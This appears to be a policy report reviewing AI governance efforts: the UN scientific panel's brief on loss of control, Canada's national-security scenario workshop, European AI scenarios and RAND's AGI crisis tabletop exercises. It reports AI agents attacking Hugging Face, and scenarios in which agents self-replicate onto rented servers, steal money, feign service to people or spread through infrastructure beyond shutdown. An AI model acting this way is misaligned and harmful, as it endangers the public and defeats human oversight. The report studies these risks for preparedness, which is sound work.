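The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate is to record scientific consensus and disagreement, and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva a week later. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, who said that it included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026). The next annual report is due before a second meeting in May 2027.

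On 21 September, the day of the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call, the panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had ended ten weeks earlier. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said the case combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen. According to the panel's page for the brief, it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

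The panel achieved this speed partly by publishing an "advance unedited version", which it can correct later. It also relied on a few sources for the facts of the attack, mainly disclosures by the two companies and METR's investigation. If OpenAI's account proved wrong, much of the brief would need rewriting, just as the central banks had to reconsider their estimates of physical losses. Guterres has invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, Asianet Newsable reports. Their evidence could reduce the panel's reliance on those few accounts.

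*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to the brief's choice of case, framing and proposed solutions, and to the panel's own lack of transparency. It argues that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects established ways of holding companies liable. The panel's press release partly answers this by identifying neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it calls the agents' own goals the graver concern, and readers who start from that concern will probably look to research on training before company law. The panel could have reduced this problem by presenting the two explanations together, since its mandate includes recording disagreement.

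### One report or two

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could do all this work. A report that covers everything governments care about, from jobs to access for poor countries, will be slow. A fast, technical report on the most advanced systems will seem narrow to countries that mainly want a share of the benefits. Line-by-line approval would win governments' support, but it would let them soften findings, especially on uncertain questions such as how likely a scenario is.

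They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council. The two groups could share some experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other to publish.

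The UN's panel covers a broad range of subjects, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but experts write its reports and governments do not approve them line by line. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might water down the treatment of risk and still fail to gain the authority that comes from governments' involvement. So far the panel does not seem to have watered down its treatment of risk, since it chose loss of control for its first brief. The concern about authority looks justified, because the United States voted against the panel's membership and, according to the preliminary report, has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

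There are now two expert-led reports, and Bengio has a leading role in both. This helps keep their terms consistent, but governments should not treat agreement between them as two independent opinions. Some would prefer to merge the reports, since few scientists have time to write for both and governments can quote whichever suits them. But a merged report could not be both quick to produce and acceptable to governments. A stronger reason to keep both is that they could serve different purposes, though at present they mostly serve the same ones.

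If governments wanted to approve an AI text line by line, they could start with a short list of definitions and capability levels, which would be less contentious than the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments could not even use the same name for the technology in their joint dialogue. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for "comparable assessments and common terminology", in the words of WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments could approve the list every few years, and independent experts could use its terms to write scenarios and revise them each year without government approval.

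## Canada's 2025 workshop: building AI scenarios with security officials

Canada held a workshop on what the next AI systems could mean for national security before governments had agreed on common scenarios. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran the one-day event with CIGI in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Analysts at the office had already warned in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that unexpected leaps in capability were likely and could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

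### From 30 combinations to five scenarios

The organisers began with three uncertainties about AI in 2030. The first was how capable it would be:

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on a few key abilities |
| Fast | Much more capable, and still heading towards human level |
| Accelerating | AGI |
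| Exponential | Superintelligence |

The second was whether people could reliably control it. The third was how many developers would be at the frontier: ten or more, a few (such as one each in the United States and China), or one with a lead that nobody could close. Five trajectories, two levels of control and three counts of developers give 30 combinations.

Nobody can discuss 30 futures in a day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list their reasons for keeping some and dropping others, and applying those reasons one at a time shows where the cuts fall:

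| Step | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Treat plateau and fast as one | A breakthrough could end a plateau at any time | 24 |
| Leave out AGI | Superintelligence would follow almost at once | 18 |
| Keep only the controllable versions of stall and fast | Weaker systems are easier to control, and people adopt reliable systems more widely, which creates more misuse and dependence | 12 |
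| Treat uncontrollable superintelligence as one case | People lose control however many such systems there are | 10 |
| Merge or drop cases that differ only in the number of developers | No specific reason | 5 |

The unexplained last step removed some interesting futures. The stall scenario assumes that many companies have caught up with the frontier, but participants who discussed it worried about monopolies. They could have examined that concern properly in a stall where one company owns the only leading model.

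These are the five scenarios, with the main risk and response that the authors attach to each. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main security risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved, but it is reliable and almost everyone uses it | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
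| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many computer tasks and may be one breakthrough from AGI | People gradually lose their say as they hand decisions to AI | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence | War fought with superintelligent systems | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
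| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls the superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose mostly extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and governments usually neglect them. That is a good reason for a one-day workshop, since security agencies already work on cybercrime every day. But the choice also affects how policies are classified. They call a policy "no regrets" if it would help in most or all scenarios, and a "necessary bet" if it mainly addresses one. Because three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, a policy that helps only against superintelligence can be classed as "no regrets".

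### What the participants said

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The published notes therefore attribute remarks to "participants", so readers cannot tell whether an intelligence officer, a professor or a company lobbyist made them. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network on defence, wrote that the exercise "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves call this the workshop's overarching finding. But they state that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations, so it is not evidence of what Canada's security agencies believe.

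The sharpest contrast in the notes is between two versions of Hyperpower. When the United States held the only superintelligence, some participants thought it might solve every problem. Others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, which better ideas would not supply. Participants also disagreed about who might start a nuclear war. Some expected a rival to strike before the gap grew too wide, while others expected the United States to use its advantage to eliminate its enemies. When China held the only superintelligence, participants identified no benefits, and some said it would mean the end of the world.

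The technology was the same in both versions, so the difference reflects how much participants trusted each government. Several called the United States an ally of Canada. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some could only suggest hoping to be on good terms with Washington. That is a weak basis for security planning, especially since nuclear war was the first risk participants named in the American version.

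They also disagreed about whether it is safer for many or few people to have advanced AI. In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. Those who discussed the stall had feared instead that cheap AI would give lone attackers skills that once took years to learn. Both fears are reasonable, because they concern systems of very different power. But a government deciding whether companies may publish a model's weights has to weigh both risks, and the workshop did not settle how powerful AI must be before concentrated control becomes the greater one.

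Some participants doubted that planning for a rogue superintelligence would help, because people may be unable to imagine the dangers. One answered that preparations often have other uses, just as wheelchair ramps help parents with prams. Several wanted to look for a superintelligence's weak points instead of assuming it would be unbeatable. The authors, however, think that once it can outthink humanity, it will most likely be too late to stop it. The group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

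Participants widely supported reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring capabilities internationally. One asked which measures and milestones governments should track, and others wanted agreed responses for when a system crossed a threshold. The notes give no values for such thresholds, and neither did the leaders' call 18 months later.

### What the authors recommend

The boldest recommendation is to hold back AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The executive summary lists it among the recommendations that participants raised, but the discussion notes contain nothing so specific. The closest passage is from the group on rogue superintelligence, which put most weight on avoiding that future through international agreements and concluded that no benefit could justify developing uncontrolled superintelligence. The recommendation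 goes further because it also covers AGI and systems that developers claim to control, so it is safer to attribute it to the report than to the participants.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on the necessary bets as well as the no-regrets policies, because AI could advance too suddenly for governments to prepare later. They included politically unrealistic ideas, noting that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine quickly changed what voters and leaders would accept. A government that starts drafting policies only after such a shock will probably be late.

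But some of the bets conflict. For the stall, the authors would remove regulatory obstacles to speed up adoption, while for the precipice they would prepare international limits on how much of society's work and decision making AI may take over. They partly reconcile the two by promoting reliable tools and restricting AI in areas such as nuclear launch. A government could also negotiate the limits now and apply them only if needed, though companies would have to invest without knowing whether the limits would take effect.

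### The year before publication

The report came out in 2026, at least ten months after the workshop, since it cites a paper from that February. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon for software tasks rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month before the workshop, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which still leaves Opus 4.5 at more than four hours.

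Precarious Precipice assumes that by 2030 AI agents can complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days. Before the report appeared, a model could already complete tasks at the lower end of that range at least half the time, on METR's measure. Other parts of the scenario, such as millions of humanoid robots in factories and specialised work, were still distant. Even so, a government that used the scenario to plan for 2030 would have had less time than the date suggests.

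The stall scenario was updated after participants discussed it in March 2025. Progress now stops at the 2026 level, although the tables still compare 2030 with 2025. The participants' comments on misuse therefore concern weaker AI than the scenario now describes.

### Scenarios with turning points

The Centre for Future Generations published a rival set of AI scenarios in 2025. According to its account of the method, staff began with 25 possible influences on AI's future and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations of answers.

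The staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128. For example, they ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a national security priority. This is debatable, since the two governments could race because they expect automated AI research, before either has achieved it.

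They grouped what was left into about ten stories and revised them over several months with comments from 20 experts. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: progress stalls and society adapts | Decentralised mayhem: hackers exploit an open model after others break its safeguards |
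| Big AI | The agent economy: European open models offer an alternative to American firms | Silicon blackmail: a few American firms threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: a treaty licenses advanced AI | Unstable pause: a US–China deal gives way to rivalry |
| Arms race | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: self-improving AI brings abundance | Loss of control: AI systems only pretended to serve people |

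The Canadian scenarios mostly describe the state of the world in 2030. The European scenarios run year by year and branch at a particular event, so a minister can see which decision might have led to a different outcome. The European scenarios also include international agreements that later come under strain. In the Canadian set, cooperation appears mainly as a recommended response, so no scenario is built around an agreement that fails.

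The disadvantage of a detailed timeline is that events overtake it. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000. Governments then hold a summit, and the United States and China set up a hotline. In reality, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the two countries announced their incident channel that September. The real agents behaved quite differently from Nova, but a government that had worked through the story would have had some of its answers ready more than a year early.

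Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight organisation whose staff had run two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, published four scenarios of its own on 10 February 2026. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) covers future capabilities, longer-term risks and opportunities, and uncertainties about the assumptions behind policy. Like the workshop's organisers, Policy Horizons does not present its scenarios as predictions, but it puts more emphasis on questioning assumptions. That may suit a department with no security role, which can start from an assumption it already holds, such as how many people will need retraining.

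### Skipping AGI

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out AGI because they expect that stage to be brief and unstable. Once a developer has one system as capable as a human expert, the developer could run many copies of it at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. But copies need chips and electricity, and experiments take time. In the European Take-off scenario, AI agents double the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but a shortage of computing power limits the overall gain to 1.5 times. These figures are fictional, though such a shortage could plausibly slow progress.

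The weakest design choice in the Canadian set is that it skips the AGI stage, moving from a world without AGI to one where superintelligence already exists. The authors want governments to bring AI companies under democratic control before those companies build superintelligence and can take over the state. Even if the AGI stage lasted only six months, those could be the last six months in which a government could do this, and the scenarios give officials no practice at making that decision.

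### No probabilities, but strong opinions

The authors assign no probabilities to the scenarios, but they call the stall "highly unrealistic" given recent trends and say much the same of the controllable superintelligence in Hypercompetition and Hyperpower. A ministry that divided its staff equally among the five scenarios would therefore assign 60 per cent of them to the three that the authors find hard to believe.

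The stall scenario isolates the effects of people adopting existing AI, and the two controllable scenarios show what could go wrong even if companies succeed in controlling the AI they build. All three are useful for discussion, but they don't show a finance minister which preparations to fund first. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have the same limitation. The Centre also considered assigning likelihoods, but decided against it because it preferred readers to examine the decisions that lead to each outcome.

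### Thirty people in a room

The notes cover seven discussions because the organisers split Hypercompetition and Hyperpower into two versions each. If each participant joined only one discussion, each group had about four people, and one forceful speaker could have swayed the rest. This may partly explain the unanimity about China.

A larger group might also have chosen different scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed US national security professionals between April and July 2026. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, ahead of automated disinformation. In the Canadian set, misuse is the main risk only in the mildest scenario. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority also thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe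 had reached or passed what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The comparison is only a rough check, because the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, and Americans in 2026 may see things differently from Canadians in 2025.

The scenario sets are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, as were Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD's scenarios, also contributed. The sets' agreement that AI may soon automate its own development therefore partly reflects this overlap.

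### Testing one policy in detail

The AI Futures Project proposes testing each AI policy against a detailed scenario. The recommendation to hold back AGI and superintelligence is a good candidate because its ambiguities become apparent only when someone has to apply it.

Suppose the United States and China adopt the policy in January 2028, and their scientists define AGI as a system that matches experts at 90 per cent of computer-based jobs. In March, a company finds that its newest model matches experts at 85 per cent, which is legal, and uses it to help train a successor. In May, the half-trained successor scores 92 per cent in tests, so the company has unintentionally broken the ban. The policy therefore needs either a lower warning level or a limit on training compute, since the company would have known in advance how much compute it was going to use.

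The company then applies for permission to continue. Scientists must estimate the risk and citizens must say how much of it they would accept, which takes nine months. Meanwhile, the Chinese government suspects that the company is still training in secret. A participant in Ottawa had raised this possibility, describing a country that pretends to destroy its superintelligence but continues in secret. The policy needs inspectors from the first day and a rule about what the company may do with the partly trained system while it waits.

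Another gap appears in the European "Unstable pause" ending, where Washington and Beijing forbid companies to release their most powerful models but let them continue development internally. Foreign safety institutes and university researchers lose access to the newest systems and can test their ideas only on older ones, so research on control falls behind. In July 2031 the American government allows a 12-month pilot for scientific work, and China copies it within days. A ban meant to last until people can show that a system is safe has to let researchers study that system.

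Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. A policy that fails in one scenario may therefore still be sound. The problems worth fixing are those that would recur in many scenarios. The researchers' loss of access is one of them, because it could follow from almost any ban on release.

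A written scenario is also limited because its author decides how everyone reacts. In the example above, Beijing waits nine months only because the story would not work otherwise. Officials playing the Chinese side might have lost patience in a week.

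## RAND's exercises: rehearsing a White House decision in an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, players decide some of those reactions. RAND, the American research institute, has run such exercises on advanced AI since at least April 2025 under the name "Day After AGI". The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI may be heading.

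According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND used this method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in the first half of 1995, when it ran an exercise set in a conflict with Iran six times. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about the first year of its AGI exercises, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far.

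### Two hours, two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Between 10 and 16 players arrive without preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but need not imitate the person who runs it. They work out what the events mean, weigh courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse and they reconsider.

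Note-takers look for the judgements that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had already written. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because the effects are too uncertain for legislators to deal with in advance. It therefore wants to know which capabilities and plans officials would need in a crisis but lack.

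RAND writes both turns of an exercise beforehand, and the second changes little in response to what the players recommend in the first. The exercise can therefore show what the players wanted to do, but not whether it would have worked.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the earliest published report, came out in October 2025. It summarises six runs, which would have involved 60 to 96 players at the usual group size. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims amounts to AGI.

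Players struggled to decide whether to believe either claim. They could not tell if 12 months was realistic, and the company asking for help was itself the source of the claim that it deserved it. To speed up American developers, players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also considered ways to slow China down and to reach an understanding with Beijing.

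The groups did not settle on one of these. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American work or counter Chinese progress. Players who prioritised safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an entente. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures and unsettling relations with a nuclear-armed rival.

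How much time players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Negotiators would have the same problem if they wrote "AGI" into a threshold without defining it. The players could agree that the government should prepare by becoming able to assess frontier AI at home and abroad, and by setting up a framework for dealing with AI companies before one of them asks for help.

### Robot Insurgency

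Smith and colleagues report on four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. At the start of the crisis, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread through networks everywhere and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

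In the first turn, every group argued about the culprit, because each suspect called for a different response:

| Suspect | What players wanted to do | Where that leaves China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Indispensable partner |

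A government cannot mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off some without switching off everything, and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

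In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the group would need to coordinate anything. All four groups considered cooperation with Beijing vital and wished a back channel for it already existed.

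Smith and colleagues turn these wishes into a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks, including rapid analysis of AI models, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists in computer networks. They offer these as candidates for investment, and do not claim to have tested any of them or to know which are worth their cost.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year after these runs. The attack killed nobody, but it offers a rough check on the scenario. Nine days after it began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so the week in the scenario was about right. That conclusion came from the company rather than the government, which fits the players' view that officials would need help from AI laboratories to find the source.

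### A pandemic and a vanishing advantage

RAND has also written a biological scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 players. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens an existing threat or changes it altogether, and about whether to restrict the models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better outbreak surveillance, which would help whatever the origin of the virus.

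The scenario shows a gap in this report's running example, the objective that no AI system gives a small group the means to cause mass casualties. If the accident happened in a state laboratory, the objective would not cover the pandemic.

Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, begins when American intelligence learns of LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that repairs software at unprecedented speed. The United States starts to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry, banks and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan, and the evidence against Beijing is inconclusive. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players in the six sessions wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model.

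This is roughly how Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave when a rival pulls ahead. But the standoff they describe is stable only if each side can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Many players were ready to strike even though they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had advanced.

### Who was in the room

Serving officials took part in Robot Insurgency, including political appointees, civil servants and several military officials. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues count current and former officials together, as seven "principals" and ten staff. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from a run with 11 officials and no analysts to one with 12 players, of whom one was an official and nine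 were junior analysts.

These were RAND's exercises, not the government's. RAND started the project and paid for it with its own income and philanthropic gifts. Officials played for two hours in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their departments to anything, and the government does not have to respond to the report.

### Intelligence Rising

British and American researchers have used a role-play called Intelligence Rising to game the longer rivalry that leads up to such a crisis. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which grew out of work at Oxford and Cambridge. It normally has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which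 shows which inventions depend on earlier ones. The teams choose without knowing each other's moves, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Each team's success depends partly on four scores, for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, which change with the results.

The limit of two actions makes attention scarce. A government that spends one on negotiating a treaty has only one left for everything else.

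Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. In these games, races between teams tended to destabilise the world, and company interests were hard to align with national ones. International agreements emerged repeatedly and then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

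The evidence for these patterns comes from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, and one stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so racing in the results is unsurprising. The agreements are more interesting because teams choose their own policy actions and repeatedly used some of them to cooperate.

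### Exercises with governments behind them

The closest public counterpart to an official AI crisis exercise is a set of three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

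Their crisis concerned FlowGPT, a model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion, and officials had only the company's own account of the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so any influence the government had over the first developer was now of little use.

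The officials lost time deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Afterwards, their priorities included agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance, reviewing how exposed national systems were, and having independent technical staff who could evaluate a model. They saw public funding and procurement as a way to make developers hand over more information.

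NATO has rehearsed a crisis in which AI was one of the attackers' tools. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes a three-day exercise in the Polish city of Bydgoszcz, hosted by a joint NATO-Ukraine centre. Ukrainian specialists played the attackers without a script, so the exercise could show the defenders losing. They caused power cuts, floods and a banking failure in a fictional country and filled social media with AI-generated messages against its government. The NATO teams successfully defended the infrastructure in two of three scenarios. A German officer, Yvonne Rotter, said the Ukrainians worked faster and had stronger AI skills, and that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

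Canada's government co-hosted its 2025 workshop to develop scenarios, not to rehearse decisions. Other governments may well have held AI exercises in secret, since an honest after-action report lists a country's weaknesses. No other country learns from a secret exercise, whereas dozens of countries practise together for a nuclear accident in ConvEx.

### How much can four runs show?

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to attack the agents. Because players in the same room influence each other, this counts as four observations rather than 50. Even if RAND had picked the groups at random, this result would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with as few as 47 per cent of all such groups wanting to attack.

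RAND replies that it is not conducting a poll, and Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. A single run can be enough to reveal a missing plan. If a group asks for a list of systems to unplug and none exists, that gap remains regardless of how the next group behaves. But the exercises showed only that players believed the government had no good way to shut systems down. Most players were analysts, who may not know what classified plans exist, so someone in government would have to check.

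The small numbers matter more if RAND wants to show that a capability would help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a distinction by the researcher Elizabeth Bartels between games that explore how experts understand a problem and games that vary conditions to see what changes. RAND's published exercises are mainly exploratory. Smith and colleagues plan to vary the conditions next, for example by letting some groups identify the attacker quickly.

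That would take many more games. Suppose that half of all groups recommend a military strike when the attacker is unknown, and one in five do when they can identify it quickly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, RAND would need about 39 groups of each kind, or roughly 1,000 players. RAND has run enough exercises in total to make this conceivable, but has spread them over many scenarios.

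Some researchers design games as experiments from the start. The designers of Tantalus, a game about deterrence in cyberspace, write in War on the Rocks that they use games to produce large datasets from human players. A player first chooses an action and then receives any threats the other players have made, so researchers can in principle see whether a threat changes the player's plan. Such games need tight rules, which leave players less room to come up with ideas the designers did not anticipate.

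AI players would be even cheaper. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Until researchers know why AI systems escalate, even a thousand such games would be better evidence about the models than about presidents.

More games also produce more notes than analysts can easily read. For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, published in 2026, the team used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from 26 games, then reviewed the result. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games. Both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so their games may overlap and can't safely be counted as 52 separate pieces of evidence.

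### Scripts and findings

The designers of an exercise decide much of what it finds. In Robot Insurgency, RAND left the attacker's identity unknown, and the players concluded that they needed to identify attackers faster. RAND also stipulated that the agents had spread across the world's networks, and many players concluded that an effective response might be almost impossible. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasize the risk of losing control. Their donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on that risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

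One way to check whether a finding depends on the script is to compare exercises with different scripts. Slow attribution came up again in the seven games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, in which China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. But that script, too, makes attribution hard, because it blurs the line between protest and foreign attack. In the European exercises, where criminals were known to be misusing FlowGPT, the officials argued instead about whether they had a crisis.

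The demand for independent technical judgement is better supported. It appears in exercises where a company asks for money, where agents escape control, where criminals misuse a model and where AI puts people out of work. RAND was involved in all of these exercises, so they are not fully independent of each other. METR's visit to Anthropic provides outside support, because a real evaluator had to work with evidence that the company could withhold from the public.

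### Low stakes and an empty chair for Beijing

Players in RAND's exercises don't face the political or military consequences of a bad decision. Critics can reasonably suspect that players in Cyber Surprise were quick to recommend sabotage because no one would retaliate. But games do not always make people reckless. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that players from the American military and political elite were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in declassified US war games from the Cold War.

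Experiments also provide some evidence that role-play can predict decisions. In 2002 Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had done. Unaided judgement was right 28 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and groups that acted out the conflict 64 per cent. Those groups chose among a few listed outcomes in conflicts that had already happened, so the 64 per cent figure should not be applied to a crisis involving a technology nobody has seen.

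In a later experiment more directly relevant to RAND's format, Green and J. Scott Armstrong in 2011 asked people to predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's role. Novices were right 33 per cent of the time and experts 31 per cent, against 28 per cent for guessing. When novices took the different roles and dealt with each other, accuracy rose to 60 per cent, a benefit that came from the interaction. In the White House exercises everybody is on the American side, so players' predictions of Beijing's next move are closer to the imagined role-taking that barely beat guessing.

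RAND has since run a wider range of games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios, and *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game about how AGI would affect relations between states. European players correct for an American view of the problem, but they cannot supply a Chinese view. An exercise needs a team for that, one that plays the Chinese government and is free to surprise the other teams, preferably with members who have worked in Beijing.

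### Do exercises change what governments do?

An exercise can be right without changing policy. In September 1964, senior American officials, including national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, played Sigma II, a war game about the Vietnam conflict. In the game, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, but the United States began sustained bombing the following March.

The US health department's 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise simulated an outbreak of a respiratory virus brought by travellers from China. A draft report that October described a shortage of supplies and confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Both problems recurred when COVID-19 arrived months later. Identifying a weakness was not enough, because someone also needed the money, authority and time to fix it.

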